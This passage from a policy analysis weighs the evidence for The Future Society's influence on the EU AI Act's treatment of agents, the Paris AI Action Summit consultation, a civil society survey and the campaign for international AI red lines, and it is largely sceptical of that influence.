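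Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) turned this analysis into requests in a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, for example, but stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made. Accuracy is also hard to define for an agent that allocates housing assistance, where speed, fairness and fraud prevention conflict and no single answer is correct. They wanted technical standards to cover human oversight, continuous data collection and open-ended tasks. They also asked the AI Office to explain what model developers must do about loss of control and about harm that arises only when several agents interact.

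The Commission generally reads the law as TFS does. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, it says that agents are not a separate legal category and that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. This is weak evidence of influence, because most lawyers would reach the same conclusion from the Act's definitions.

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, helped to fund *Regulating AI Agents*, which two TFS employees co-wrote. The footnote about Noam Kolt, who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, credits Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Israel Science Foundation with supporting the research. The credit appears only in Kolt's footnote, so the money probably went to him or his laboratory, and it is not evidence of a grant to TFS.

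*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a paper by specialists outside TFS that maps the many EU laws that apply to companies providing agents, cites TFS's report on agents. The citation suggests that other researchers find the report useful. Neither the citation nor the press coverage TFS lists on its website, which includes the New York Times and Bloomberg, can substitute for an independent assessment of TFS's influence on officials.

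### Delays and enforcement

The EU began to revise the Act before all of it had taken effect. The Commission proposed a package of simplifications in November 2025, negotiators agreed on a version in May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The revision mainly delayed parts of the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* adds that the duty to watermark AI-generated content moved from August to 2 December 2026.

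TFS had praised the high-risk rules in 2024 and urged lawmakers to avoid further delay, so the postponement was a setback for part of what it supported. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply 16 months late. But the extra time could help with agents if the committees writing the standards use it to answer the questions that Gardhouse and Oueslati raised.

The provisions closest to TFS's proposals fared better. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes June 2026* (2026) found no overhaul of the Act's core obligations. The deal also strengthened the AI Office's enforcement powers, particularly over general-purpose models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

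The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes central enforcement as an advantage, because 27 national authorities have enforced the EU's data protection law unevenly. It also cites the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect.

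Whether the AI Office can move that quickly depends partly on its staff. Gardhouse and colleagues had warned that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to afford. By early October, Uuk (2026) was reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

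## What consultations and summit documents show about the international work

Summit declarations are not binding, so a recommendation can reach the final text and still change little. TFS helped run a large consultation before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the results came out early enough to compare with what governments later signed.

### The Paris consultation

TFS launched the consultation in September 2024 with four French partners: the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the government's advisory council on digital policy, and Make.org, which runs online consultations. The five organisations partnered with the French Presidency, the summit's host. The announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*, credits the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent with support. Members of the public could submit short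 proposals and vote on other people's, while academics and organisations could send written contributions on the summit's main themes.

*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the report on the public part of the consultation, counts 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502. Make.org's results page gives the same numbers of participants and votes but 649 proposals.

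The analysts classed a proposal as popular if more than 63 per cent of votes were in favour, and as controversial if less than 55 per cent were in favour and more than 20 per cent against. They then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and nine controversial ideas. The highest-ranked idea, with 86 per cent agreement, was to monitor the spread of AI and better define its role in society. Common global rules and ethics came next with 85 per cent, then protecting democracy with 84 and stronger laws with 81. Voters were divided on a proposal to stop using AI (49 per cent for, 39 against) and evenly split on using it to simplify all administrative procedures.

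The scores are high partly because only proposals that had already passed 63 per cent could count towards a popular idea. The ideas are also so broad that someone who wants to ban most uses of AI and someone who wants to subsidise them could both vote to define AI's role better.

Participants chose whether to take part, so the percentages describe votes on one website and cannot show what the public thinks. People aged 55 and over cast 53 per cent of the votes but make up 42 per cent of the French population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18 per cent and make up 29 per cent. The comparison uses French figures although the organisers presented the consultation as global. Democracy Without Borders describes a better design by another coalition, which plans to involve 10,000 people from over 100 countries, with participants from each country matching its population by age, gender and education.

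The Future Society (TFS) led the expert part of the consultation, drawing on more than 200 people from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations. TFS's *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists the experts' five priorities as global governance, shared safety standards, education, the environment and AI in the public interest. The experts' proposals were much more specific than the public's and included a report card on whether AI companies had kept their promises.

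Some experts had a stake in the answers. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to examine AI systems without exposing private data, wrote in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that its submission had inspired four recommendations, including the report card and global auditing standards. Its expertise is a good reason to listen to it, but it was likely to recommend more auditing because it works in that field.

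### How the advice compares with the outcome

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and Britain did not, as techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* noted. The table compares the consultation's main recommendations with the declaration and the summit's other results.

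| Recommendation | Result in Paris | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI for health, climate and other public needs | Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI | France's AI Commission had proposed an international fund |
| A leaderboard for energy-efficient AI | The AI Energy Score leaderboard | Work had probably begun in 2024 |
| Mandatory efficiency standards | No standards, but an observatory on AI's energy use | Greener AI was one of the summit's objectives |
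| A task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and work | The future of work was a summit theme |
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel | The panel was already in a UN agreement |
| New ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part | General support for inclusive dialogue | Global governance was a summit theme |
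| A report card on companies' promises | No report card; signatories took note of the promises | None known |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | None in the declaration | Companies had promised in Seoul to set their own |
| A global AI education initiative | None in the declaration | None known |

Governments were willing to fund projects and study problems but avoided anything that would check or restrict companies. Most of the recommendations they adopted were close to the hosts' existing plans. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* reports that contact groups with more than 800 participants had been meeting since summer 2024, before the consultation opened. Because the organisers had asked experts to write about the summit's themes, some overlap between the advice and the outcome was almost certain.

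The foundation Current AI is the clearest example of a result that did not depend on the consultation. France launched it with Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies, as Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. A project of that size takes a long time to arrange, and the consultation's report mentions the AI Commission's earlier proposal for a fund.

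The consultation is more likely to have influenced the leaderboard, because the experts' proposal was so specific. But a French government list of AI projects links to a version labelled "2024", so the companies and researchers behind it had probably started before December, when TFS and its partners were due to present their findings to the summit's organisers. Some of the experts may have known it was coming when they recommended it.

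The declaration disappointed some of TFS's allies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which has funded TFS, called it weak and said it ignored security threats, according to Euronews (2025). Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank that works with TFS, was more positive about the environmental pledge.

### The survey of 44 organisations

On the summit's last day, TFS, Renaissance Numérique and five other groups held an official side event on civil society's role in AI governance. Close to 100 experts attended, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025). Sixty-one of them suggested ways to fill gaps in AI governance, and the two lead organisations condensed the suggestions into ten options. They then circulated a survey through civil society networks, and 44 organisations ranked the options between 15 and 25 February.

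*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores from organisations' rankings of priorities, with ten points for a first choice, nine for a second, and so on. Legally binding red lines came first with 7.25, followed by independent audits with penalties (6.52), plans for handling crises (5.98), whistleblower protection (5.27) and a strong role for civil society (4.73). Regular AI summits came last, with 3.16.

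The scores do not establish the "overwhelming consensus" the authors saw on binding measures. Red lines averaged 7.25, which corresponds to a rank between third and fourth. That could mean that nearly everyone ranked them about there, or that many groups put them first and a large minority put them near the bottom. If every organisation had ranked all ten options, the averages would add up to 55. They add up to 48.8, so some organisations must have left options out, whether from opposition, indifference or lack of time.

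The wording of the first option also made agreement easier. It covered "high-risk or uncontrollable" systems that conflict with human rights, so a group opposed to police facial recognition and a group worried about losing control of advanced AI could both rank it first. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was modest and could not represent all of civil society.

### The call for red lines

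TFS's most visible campaign addressed the survey's top priority. On 22 September 2025, TFS, the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched a call for governments to agree on AI red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at a high-level UN meeting in New York. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

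The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but it endorses none in particular and says that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. Leaving these open makes it easier to attract signatures, but it also means that the signatories have not agreed on what to prohibit. The signatories include Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI safety legislation in California. Both are legislators who were already working on AI law before the call existed.

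Unusually, the organisers published a timetable against which others can judge their progress. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva define a clear list in July. Under this plan, either a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing governments would follow by the end of the year, opening the way to treaty negotiations.

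### The Athens Roundtable and New Delhi

TFS used the Athens Roundtable to develop the idea. The conference's seventh edition brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. Speakers came from the European Commission's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, NATO and Anthropic. India's high commissioner to Britain also spoke, as did the president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of TFS's donors. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) names no sponsors, although sponsorship of the Roundtable has supplied about a tenth of TFS's revenue.

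The day consisted of public panels and two closed sessions, one on unacceptable risks and one on serious AI incidents. TFS published a report on the conference and a summary of each session. The main recommendations were international red lines and shared systems for reporting incidents, whose data would show when an AI system was approaching a red line. Participants also saw more value in strengthening existing international forums than in relying mainly on new institutions, and thought medium-sized powers could help bring regions together.

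TFS's documented work for New Delhi is limited. The survey report had advised the hosts to set up working groups on red lines and to check whether companies had kept their earlier promises. The red lines campaign held a workshop in the city during the summit. Its progress account mentions the workshop but no endorsement of red lines by the attending governments, so the first step in its timetable appears to have failed.

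The campaign reports that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Their independence is doubtful, because the campaign convened the workshops and its own list of examples covers all six areas. TFS's summary of the London discussion, one of the six, mentions only four of these areas and adds control of critical infrastructure, though it isn't presented as complete.

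### Governments' response

According to the campaign, its organisers have been in touch with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and officials from Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere have attended its workshops. It also names China's premier, the US vice president and Pope Francis among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails since the launch. But Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch, and the United States would not sign even the non-binding Paris declaration.

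Finland's call of September 2026, which had thirty backers, is stronger evidence that governments were starting to act. It mentioned an oversight body similar to one that the red lines campaign had proposed, which was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call also fits the view in London that medium-sized powers could help build agreement.

These similarities do not show that TFS influenced the call. By 2024, well before the red lines campaign began, France's AI Commission had proposed a world organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems. The safeguard failures cited in the call gave Finland's president a more immediate reason to act, and TFS's own recommendations came too late to affect the text. No trace of the Athens Roundtable has been found in a later government decision, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of the enforceable agreement that the red lines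 campaign wanted by the end of the month.

### The value of convening

Convening can still be useful without leaving such a trace. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* credited the working groups and open calls before Paris with bringing in a broad range of advice. Small organisations, especially in poorer countries, rarely get meetings with the officials who draft declarations, and a consultation lets them send in proposals. Closed sessions also let diplomats and company researchers test ideas they cannot yet support in public. The red lines campaign points to the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which medium-sized powers and civil society groups achieved even though the largest military powers stayed out.

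Critics doubt that taking part gives these groups much influence. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, argued that the summits are not designed to bring about change and called for a new way of involving outside groups. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observed that companies and investors looked for business in Paris while everyone else seemed to be at a separate summit. On this account, TFS could bring many experts together on the last day without reaching the people who had negotiated the declaration.

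Attendance and signatures are weak evidence against this criticism. A former president can sign an open letter in a minute and loses nothing if governments ignore it. Attending a workshop commits an official to no more than attending a meeting in Brussels does.
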